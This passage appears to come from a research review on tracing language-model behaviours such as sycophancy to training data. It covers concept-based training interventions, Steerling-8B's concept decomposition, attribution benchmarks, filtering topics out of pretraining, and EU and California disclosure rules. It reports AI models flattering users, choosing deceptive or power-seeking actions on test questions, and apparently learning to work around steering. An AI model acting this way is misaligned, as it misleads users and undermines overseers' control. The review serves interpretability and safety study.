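Here s estimates the log of the concept score, for example from a probe or a concept direction, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, the flattering answer became four times as likely as the other. With λ = 1, the two are equally likely, and with λ = 2, the flattering answer is a quarter as likely. With a negative λ, training rewards the concept more than it would with the data alone. The researchers used this to make a model more playful, though its benchmark scores fell somewhat.

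They first tried all four on five traits they had planted: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and using "goblin" in metaphors, the last modelled on a habit that OpenAI had to trace. To plant each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the supervised fine-tuning answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer showed the trait. This was enough to teach every trait, and the goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions.

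All four interventions reduced the planted traits, but filtering was less reliable for most traits. The researchers filtered tokens instead of whole examples because removing the altered examples would have undone the experiment. Filtering tokens suits the goblin habit, which consists of particular words. Overconfidence is spread through a whole answer, so deleting the most overconfident words leaves much of it in place.

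The researchers also had to add examples of the traits to the supervised fine-tuning data. Preference training makes some of a model's existing answers more likely, so it can do little to strengthen a trait the model almost never shows.

### When concepts come in bundles

The interventions worked less well on behaviour the model had learned from Dolci itself. The reward formula assumes that concepts are independent, but real ones often occur together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only bold type, for instance, the model also used fewer emojis, tables and horizontal lines. Probes trained to detect one kind of formatting had apparently learned to detect decorated text in general. Sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting, possibly because the uses of bold were split among several features.

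For safety, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Steering the model towards refusal while it trained on the chosen answers made the refusal direction less effective. The chosen answers were teaching the model to comply, and the researchers suspect that it learned to work around the steering. Steering on the rejected answers instead, so that the steering accounted for the refusals in them, worked better.

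Of the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The other results still help show where the behaviours came from. For example, after the researchers filtered examples of questionable fan fiction out of the preference data, preference training continued to increase that behaviour. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. An investigator who found the plausible cause in the preference data and looked no further would have missed this larger one.

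Flattery followed the same pattern. The model was already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training changed its scores on general sycophancy tests only slightly. Penalising flattery in the reward returned the model roughly to its earlier level, and a very strong penalty mainly damaged its other abilities. These results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 3.

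### Labelling a trillion tokens

Bhalla and colleagues named features after finding them, but Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, chose the names first and then trained a model to use them. To build Atlas, the company's labelling system, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose and tone, producing 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

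The final library had 33,732 labels, including some from fixed lists. A smaller model trained on the labelled chunks then applied the library to the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers who want to trace a behaviour to a concept usually lack a list of the documents that carry that concept, and this labelling provides one.

The list's accuracy depends on the labels. A language model rated the smaller model's labels 2.94 on average and the original labels 3.50, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means that a concept is minimally present. The original labels also record only the concepts that someone found in a chunk, so a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent. And most labels describe subject matter. Science accounts for 38% of the library, while the fixed lists contain only about 80 labels for tone and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. Someone investigating a sycophantic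 chatbot needs to find texts that flatter, but a subject label for flattery would find essays on the topic.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most typical of its chunks, measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

Words were scored for each label by how much more frequent they are in chunks with that label than in the corpus as a whole. People who saw only the words thought they formed a recognisable concept 55% of the time and an incoherent one 17% of the time. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing the names' source. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. The language model is evidently good at naming groups of words. But 34 concepts are about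 0.1% of the library, and the study didn't test whether the right chunks had received each label.

### Dividing a prediction among concepts

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained on the labelled corpus, is a concept bottleneck model like the bird classifier described earlier, but it writes text. Just before it chooses a word, it splits its final activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

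The labelled part k is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part u is built the same way, but its units have no names, and training determines what they represent. It has about three times as many units as there are labelled concepts. The residual ε is what remains after subtracting k and u from h.

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. Each score comes from multiplying the activations by a fixed list of numbers for that word, W_word, so the score splits into the same three parts:

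score(word) = k · W_word + u · W_word + ε · W_word

Suppose the model is completing "Your business plan is" and gives "brilliant" a score of 5. With invented numbers, the score might break down like this:

| Part | Activation | Effect on "brilliant" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (labelled) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Business planning (labelled) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Formal tone (labelled) | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
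| All unknown units | | | 2.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

If an investigator sets flattery to zero here and changes nothing else, the score of "brilliant" falls from 5.0 to 3.2. What the model writes also depends on the scores of competing words. Suppose "risky" had a score of 3.5, to which flattery contributed −0.9. Without flattery, its score rises to 4.4. "Brilliant" was about 4.5 times as likely as "risky" before the change, and afterwards "risky" is about 3.3 times as likely as "brilliant". A concept that raised every word's score equally would have no effect on these probabilities.

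The sum is exact, unlike the influence estimates in the previous section. But the residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts would add up even if the labels were meaningless. The sum also covers only the model's last step. It shows that flattery raised the score of "brilliant", but not why the earlier layers made flattery so active, or which training texts taught the model to do so. Finding those texts would still require a retraining test, which the labels would make easier to set up because they mark which chunks to remove.

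### How much the labels explain

To measure how much of a prediction the residual leaves unexplained, Madsen and colleagues calculate the "concept contribution":

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a word's score. Steerling-8B averages 87.6% after its main training and a shorter second stage. This figure includes the unknown units as well as the labelled concepts, so it is an upper limit for the labelled share, which could be far lower. In the example, the concept contribution is 4.3 / 5.0 = 86%, but the three labelled concepts account for only 1.9 / 5.0 = 38%.

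The researchers could have reached 100% by removing the residual, but they kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. They also trained the unknown units to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out, so a high score partly shows that this training worked. For someone trying to find out why the model flatters, a large contribution from unknown units isn't much more helpful than a large residual. In the second stage of training, the researchers limited the model to 32 labelled concepts and 128 unknown units at a time, which at least makes the list of contributions short enough to read.

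### When a label describes only part of a variable

A labelled concept can also encode more than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Its calculated contribution would still be correct, in that changing the variable would change the score by the predicted amount, but anyone reading the name would think sport had caused the change.

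Leakage arises because the model has to predict text as well as detect concepts. If a little information about gender in the sports variable improves its predictions, training rewards putting it there. To discourage this, the researchers replaced the model's estimates of the labelled concepts with the correct labels, every time at the start of training and half the time later. They phased this out in the second stage because correct labels aren't available when people use the model. A separate part of the training still penalised wrong estimates.

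None of the four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage. In one, a language model judges whether the words most strongly associated with a concept match its label. The sports variable could easily pass despite leakage, because its top words might all be about sport. Another measure checks that the labelled and unknown parts don't carry the same information, but it can't detect extra information found only in the labelled part. A more direct test would compare texts about the same sport that differ in gender to see whether the sports variable changes.

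Leakage could mislead an investigation of sycophancy. If the flattery variable also encoded a cheerful tone, as the direction found by Yang and colleagues may, its contribution of 1.8 might come mostly from the cheerfulness. A developer who removed the flattering texts and retrained the model could then see little change.

### Similar texts are not causes

Guide Labs also built a tool that retrieves training texts for anything Steerling-8B writes. A separate embedding model first turned all 11 billion chunks of training text into lists of numbers. For a given passage of output, the tool averages Steerling-8B's activations and uses a small network to convert the average into a list in the same format. It then returns the chunks whose lists are closest to that one.

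Madsen and colleagues call this training data attribution, but under the heading "Similarity not causation" they write that they don't claim to measure influence. They say the tool finds training texts that the model represents similarly to its output. Even this slightly overstates what the tool does. They argue that such a search is meaningful if it uses the model's own representation of the training texts, but the stored numbers come from a different model, and the small network has to translate between the two.

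Their accuracy figure doesn't test the translation either. They searched for 1,000 stored chunks using those chunks' own numbers, and the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the database did little harm, but not that the texts retrieved for Steerling's own writing have much to do with how the model learned to write it.

Guide Labs' announcement *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), published five months before the paper, made a stronger claim. It describes tracing outputs to the training documents that "shaped" them, but its own examples give good reason to doubt that wording. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the tool retrieved a passage about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. For the opening of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, it retrieved a text about disproving statements with counterexamples.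 These texts are on related subjects, but the model can't have learned from the Lincoln passage that Obama was the 44th president.

Retrieval can still help find candidate documents. If a model recites a private phone number and the search finds a document containing the same number, that document is a likely source. But for a habit such as flattery, the search would return flattering texts whether or not they had caused the habit.

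### Scale and cost

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of models smaller than Steerling-8B to find out how well concept labelling works as models grow. All four of their interpretability measures improved as computing power increased by a factor of a thousand. The trend may partly reflect the size of the concept library, which was the same for every model. The concept components made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

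The researchers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results, with mixed success. They predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 from computing power alone, and the model reached 0.876. For the overlap between the labelled and unknown parts, where lower is better, the prediction was 2.16 and the result was 1.55. A second formula used model size and training data as separate inputs. It fitted the small models better but predicted an overlap of 0.62. More training didn't always help. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and concepts matched their labels best in the first third.

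Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and none is newer than early 2025. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models about 45%.

These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept labels reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. For instance, Steerling-8B fills in blanked-out words in blocks of 64 tokens, while most language models write one token after another. The small models are a fairer test, since the researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without the concept components. They conclude that the components reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale, although they tested only four levels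 of computing power for each type of model.

### Using the concepts to change behaviour

Steering tests whether the labelled concepts really control what the model writes. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues found that steering worked less well than naming and describing the concept in the prompt. On a combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently, with a maximum of 2, steering scored 1.02 and prompting scored 1.16. Some of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. In the second stage, they trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and its score rose to 1.15. Steering therefore works partly because of this extra training, not only because the concepts are labelled.

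Nearly all of these results come from Guide Labs, which develops Steerling-8B. It reports that suppressing harmful concepts, or copying the concept activations of a refusal, cut the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. It compares this favourably with fine-tuning on 10,000 corrected examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of Llama, so any difference may be partly due to the models rather than the methods. The result also doesn't show how often the same intervention would make Steerling-8B refuse harmless requests.

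*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and reached the much less favourable conclusion that interpretability methods could not correct the models' errors, even when their internal representations were nearly perfect. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of Madsen and colleagues, because it replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values, whereas they add a concept's direction in earlier layers. The paper also describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, although medicine accounts for only about 8% of the library.

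## How are concept attributions tested?

A retraining test is the most direct way to check a concept attribution. Few people can afford to repeat pretraining, so researchers mostly check attribution methods on small models or on facts they planted themselves. In one such benchmark, plain keyword search worked where most influence methods failed. Some researchers have repeated pretraining with a whole topic removed or added. Doing so changed what the models knew and how they answered questions about AI conduct, but post-training shrank some of the effects and reversed one.

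### What a retraining test costs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training its 6.9-billion-parameter model from start to finish took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or roughly $35,000. The model was far behind the best of its day. A retraining test for flattery would need at least one comparable model trained without the flattering text. Because two runs on the same data also differ by chance, a careful test would need several models trained with that text and several without. Testing this one concept with five of each would cost about $350,000.

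Most retraining tests repeat only part of the training. Kowal and colleagues repeated fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues repeated the part of pretraining in which induction heads form. Investigators who lack the original data can fine-tune a model on documents from a substitute corpus to test whether such text can produce the behaviour. None of these tests would detect a cause that acted earlier in training.

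### Predicting many small retrainings

A common check on attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data, then ask whether the attribution scores predict which subsets produce more of the behaviour. For subsets S₁ to S_m,

LDS = rank correlation between B(T(S_j)) and Σ τᵢ, over every i in S_j

Here τᵢ is the attribution score of example i, and B and T are the behaviour and the training procedure, as before. Suppose a method gives four dialogues, A to D, flattery scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Researchers then train four models on two dialogues each:

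| Training set | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Answers that flatter | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| A and C | 7 | 2 | 60% | 1 |
| B and C | 6 | 3 | 58% | 2 |
| C and D | 2 | 4 | 40% | 4 |

If d is the difference between the two ranks in a row, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4

A perfect ordering would score 1, and an unrelated one would score about 0.

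In practice, researchers use more subsets. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 50. Training a model like Tice and colleagues' on 50 subsets, each with half the data, would cost nearly $900,000, so LDS results come from much smaller models.

LDS compares only ranks, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold can still get a perfect score. Random subsets are also a poor test for a widespread concept. If 10,000 documents in a large corpus contain flattery, a random half will nearly always contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. All the retrained models will have trained on nearly the same amount of flattery, so a high LDS is little evidence that the method can predict how a model trained on none would behave.

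Zhang and colleagues also argue that LDS can't test whether the scores explain one particular trained model, which some attribution methods are designed to do. The retrained models differ in their data and often in their random starting points, so LDS measures how well the scores suit a training procedure in general. In one of their experiments, they calculated scores with TRAK for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before and after fine-tuning it on the data in question. The scores from the model before fine-tuning got an LDS of 0.18, and those from the fine-tuned model got 0.16, so a method can evidently do well on LDS without using the trained model.

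This flaw matters mainly to people trying to explain an existing model. Ilyas and Engstrom's remedy of fixing the starting parameters and the data order would help, but only people who control the training can use it.

### When examples overlap

The made-up method went wrong on A and B, as adding up separate scores can when two dialogues are near-copies. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, add a penalty for such overlap:

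predicted effect of a set = Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

The score aᵢ is for one example alone, uᵢ is the direction in which that example pushes the model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The double bars mean length, so examples that push the same way give a longer total and a larger penalty. Suppose A and B both push along (1, 0), C pushes along (0, 1), D has no effect, and λ is 2. The predictions for the four training sets become 1, 3, 2 and 0, which matches the order from retraining. The actual method rescales each term and chooses the weights on separate tasks.

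Min and colleagues tested this by retraining a 50-million-parameter model on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool. They chose a small model because they had to retrain it for every subset. Averaged over five tests of knowledge and reasoning, GRASP had an LDS of 0.36. TracIn, which follows gradients through training, had 0.17, TRAK had 0.12, and BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, had 0.05. GRASP also calculates the individual scores differently, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

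None of these tests measured a trait like flattery, and even the best method's predictions were only moderately accurate.

### Invented encyclopedia articles

Researchers can avoid much of this retraining by teaching a model facts that exist nowhere else. They then know which documents state each fact and can check whether a method finds them.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that don't exist. They also made altered versions. Some kept the facts but changed the wording. Others, called anti-documents, kept the subject, the style and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. They continued pretraining nine open models, with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on this material. They then asked questions and had each method rank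 the documents that might support the answer.

They compared eleven kinds of text search with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the answer and the activations each document produces. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers with known sources, with anti-documents as examples of what to reject. The table shows the percentage of answers for which a correct document was in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The text-search column shows the best result from the eleven searches for each model and type of question.

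| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The best text searches were semantic. Word matching found a correct document at most 0.1% of the time for the two largest models, but this is a weak test of keyword search because the method used was MinHash, which estimates what share of their word sequences two texts have in common. A five-word answer makes up so little of an article that the two would score close to zero even if the article contained the answer word for word.

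ScoringModel's advantage depends on thousands of training answers with known sources, and nobody has such a collection for flattery. Li and colleagues didn't compare any influence methods, and they warn that a document's high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". The models had also seen the reworded articles, so the benchmark can show that a document supports an answer, but not which version the model learned it from.

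### Synthetic functions and rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared influence methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For their benchmark, CATT, they taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model two kinds of invented knowledge. One is a set of functions, each of which always returns the same value and has a name made from new tokens. The other is a set of rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. The researchers varied how many documents they used to teach each fact. For the functions, they could also add distractors, which were worded like the test questions but were about other functions.

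The tests measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method ranked at the top. TRAK's recall was about 0.9 with one document per function and below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other six gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

A method that compared the model's own final-layer activations did badly throughout. BM25 did well throughout because every function had a unique name and every rule had its own vocabulary. It wouldn't do as well with flattery, which has no unique name to search for. The effect of repetition is more worrying, because a concept in real training data may appear in thousands of documents.

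Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. A document's score normally combines the scores of all its tokens, but only a few of those tokens state the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The usual loss is on the left, and an alternative based on the odds, without the factor 1 − p, is on the right. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01. For a filler word with p = 0.5, the factor is 0.5, so the usual loss gives the filler word 50 times as much weight relative to the fact as the alternative does. The word that matters most can therefore contribute almost nothing to the score because the model has learned it.

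Recall improved when the researchers switched to the odds-based gradient and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test of the simplest gradient method, recall was 0.01 with neither change, between 0.30 and 0.35 with either one alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes improved recall by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

CATT also reports a retraining test on a separate set of real facts, in which the highest-ranked documents were removed and the model was trained again. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the odds-based version. For EK-FAC, the odds-based version increased the drop from 30% to 46%. These results are better evidence about causes than recall because they measure what the model loses. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test, and the best number to keep probably depends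 on how widely the evidence is spread. Selecting tokens might not help with flattery, which can run through a whole answer. Concept Influence changes the query but keeps the usual training gradient, so it may suffer from the same dilution, though CATT didn't include it.

### Removing a topic from pretraining

Researchers can test a concept's effect by removing the topic from the data and pretraining a model on the rest, whereas planted facts test the attribution methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from relevant papers. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They repeated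 some of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training text the same.

On multiple-choice questions about the topic, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. But a filter this broad also removes harmless biology, so the 12-point drop in the harder version measures the effect of removing everything on the list.

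The knowledge missing from the filtered models was hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore it, although the same fine-tuning quickly undid a safeguard added after training. The filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train the models to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't cover ordinary post-training.

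They suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, than for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. Sycophancy is also a tendency, so deleting flattering text might have less effect than one would expect from the biology result.

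### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave. Their baseline was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, with a new final stage of pretraining. For a second model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-human characters. This affected 9.3% of the main data and 7.9% of the final-stage data. Two more models were trained on all the original text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total. The documents described AIs choosing harmful actions for one model and good actions for the other.

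The test had 4,174 questions on subjects including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, each with a choice between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, on the Dolci data that Bhalla and colleagues later analysed. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action after post-training, with no system prompt.

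| Pretraining data | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | Post-trained, covered questions | Post-trained, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad-AI text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good-AI text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Removing AI text lowered the rate by 14 points in the base model. After post-training, the gap on the same questions was between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. Adding text about good AIs had a much larger effect, most of which remained after post-training. This result shows that adding such text can change a model's choices, but not how much of the original model's behaviour came from the AI text already in its training data.

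Training on text about bad AIs made the base model slightly worse on the covered questions, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. They also saw the bad-action rate drop early in the final stage of pretraining, although the proportion of bad-AI text had not changed, and they couldn't explain why. The timing of the text mattered a great deal. When they added about a tenth as much bad-AI text, and only near the end of pretraining, the base models chose the bad action 67% to 74% of the time. After post-training, they did so about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. A retraining test that fixed the amount of text but ignored its position could have led to the opposite conclusion.

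These numbers are uncertain because each kind of data had only one training run, and the reported error margins cover changes in question wording, not chance differences between runs. The unfiltered base model's 45% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. That model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, which would pull its score towards 50% whatever its other tendencies. This bias may explain part of the 14-point gap.

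The form of the text also seems to matter. In a separate comparison, fiction with kind and reliable AI characters had much less effect than the synthetic documents, which resembled the test situations and described the AI's choice directly. "Text about well-behaved AI" may therefore describe the cause too broadly. The text about well-behaved AI changed the answers to these questions but didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

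### Judging attribution by what it improves

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue for a more practical standard. An attribution method should identify properties of good or bad training data, and developers should then use those properties to choose data for a new model. The method is worth using if the new model is better than one trained on data chosen by a method that needs less compute, such as a simple classifier, when both approaches use the same total compute. That total includes the attribution itself, so if finding the property took 10% of the compute, the competing approach can use that 10% for more training or for trying other data mixtures.

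The paper, which reports no new experiments, discusses one in which Coalson and others traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but the model got noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores had mixed toxic passages with function words and stray tokens in harmless text, the same dilution that Yu and colleagues found with a planted fact. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues point out that the test stayed within one corpus, and that nobody has shown the method beats a low-compute toxicity classifier once the compute for the influence scores is included.

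They also argue that developers shouldn't simply use more of whatever was most influential before, because text that helped a model learn a skill may be useless once the model has it. They see explanation as the distinctive use of attribution, since an explanation of why certain documents mattered can be tested on other data, while a ranking of those documents applies to the training run that produced it. They say their position fails if, given equal resources, selecting new data by properties found this way doesn't work better than selection methods that are less resource-intensive.

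An auditor might want a different standard. An explanation of why a chatbot flatters can be correct even if a classifier that needs little compute would have picked better data for the next one. A change to the data can also improve a model even though the explanation that led to it was wrong, as Matlin and colleagues acknowledge.

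## How much do developers disclose about their training data?

Developers of the leading commercial models now publish short summaries of their training data, largely because European Union law requires it. These summaries can show, for example, that a model's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens and came partly from the web, but not how much of it concerned deception or medical advice. A few fully open projects publish the text itself, though even they omit some of the information needed for concept attribution.

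### The European template

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind most chatbots. Any company that puts one on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and the detail required depends on where the data came from:

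| Source of data | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it scraped | Names of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
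| Data from users | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources, such as human labelling | A description |

Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. It doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, the individual works it used, or the details of how it curated them.

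A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave a dataset of 290 billion tokens unnamed. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with 6,000 coding tasks, so a dataset far too small to need naming can still change a model's behaviour.

The Commission designed the summaries mainly to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, but it also hopes researchers will use them to study the risks of the data. A newspaper can use a list of domains to check whether a company scraped its site. The list is much less useful for tracing flattery, because one discussion forum can contain both gushing praise and blunt criticism. Companies may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks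 confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure the size of the content and whether to count the top 10% separately for text, images and other types.

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that it did not postpone the requirement for summaries.

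Many companies did little before enforcement began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only very brief descriptions of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 in early December, along with 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it found none. In August, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies for information about their safety measures and how they train their models, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

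### Looking for a concept in two summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, about three months after the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. It describes the kinds of site it scraped, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites, but does not list the domains. It may also train on data from people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their privacy settings. It made synthetic data with its own models, including GPT-5.4, and with unnamed third-party models.

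Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and is dated 23 July 2026, the day the model reached the EU market. Anthropic also names Common Crawl and mentions datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. It describes web domains by kind of site and by endings such as .com and .org. It discloses more than OpenAI about human feedback, stating that the training data includes preference data from reinforcement learning and may include chats that users rated with thumbs buttons. It does not name any of the models that generated its synthetic data.

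Someone investigating deception would learn almost nothing from either document. OpenAI lists safety among the purposes of its synthetic data, but doesn't say whether that data includes examples of deception for the model to avoid. There are only slight hints about medical advice. OpenAI used scientific content and worked with experienced professionals, some of whom may have been doctors, to create examples of real-world tasks. The summary doesn't show how much medical text there was or whether any of it was wrong. This matters because Kowal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice could make a model's other answers more malicious.

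The models' habit of mentioning goblins allows a better test, because OpenAI has separately explained how it arose. A reader of the GPT-5.5 summary could learn that GPT-5.4, which had the habit, wrote some of the training data, and this is one way the habit could have spread. But the template doesn't cover rewards, so the reader would not learn about the reward for the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI identified as the habit's origin.

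Some of this information was already available in less detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of Claude 4's training data. The description lists public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally.

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries of training data for transparency and usefulness. GPT-5.5's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received C and D+. Pleias, a small French developer, received A+ on both for one of its summaries. The lab is mainly interested in whether people can use the summaries to enforce their rights, so a high grade doesn't mean an investigator could trace a concept.

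In August 2026, the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not said which version. Anyone can download any version, so naming it would let investigators search the pages a company started from. They still wouldn't know which pages the company's filters had removed. The summaries are also hard to compare. Kieran Maynard notes on a personal blog that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, so a blank does not mean "no".

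### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to the state's residents to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists required details including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law also covers when the developer first used the datasets and whether it used synthetic data. A developer could provide all these details without saying whether the data covers a particular concept, such as deception or medical advice.

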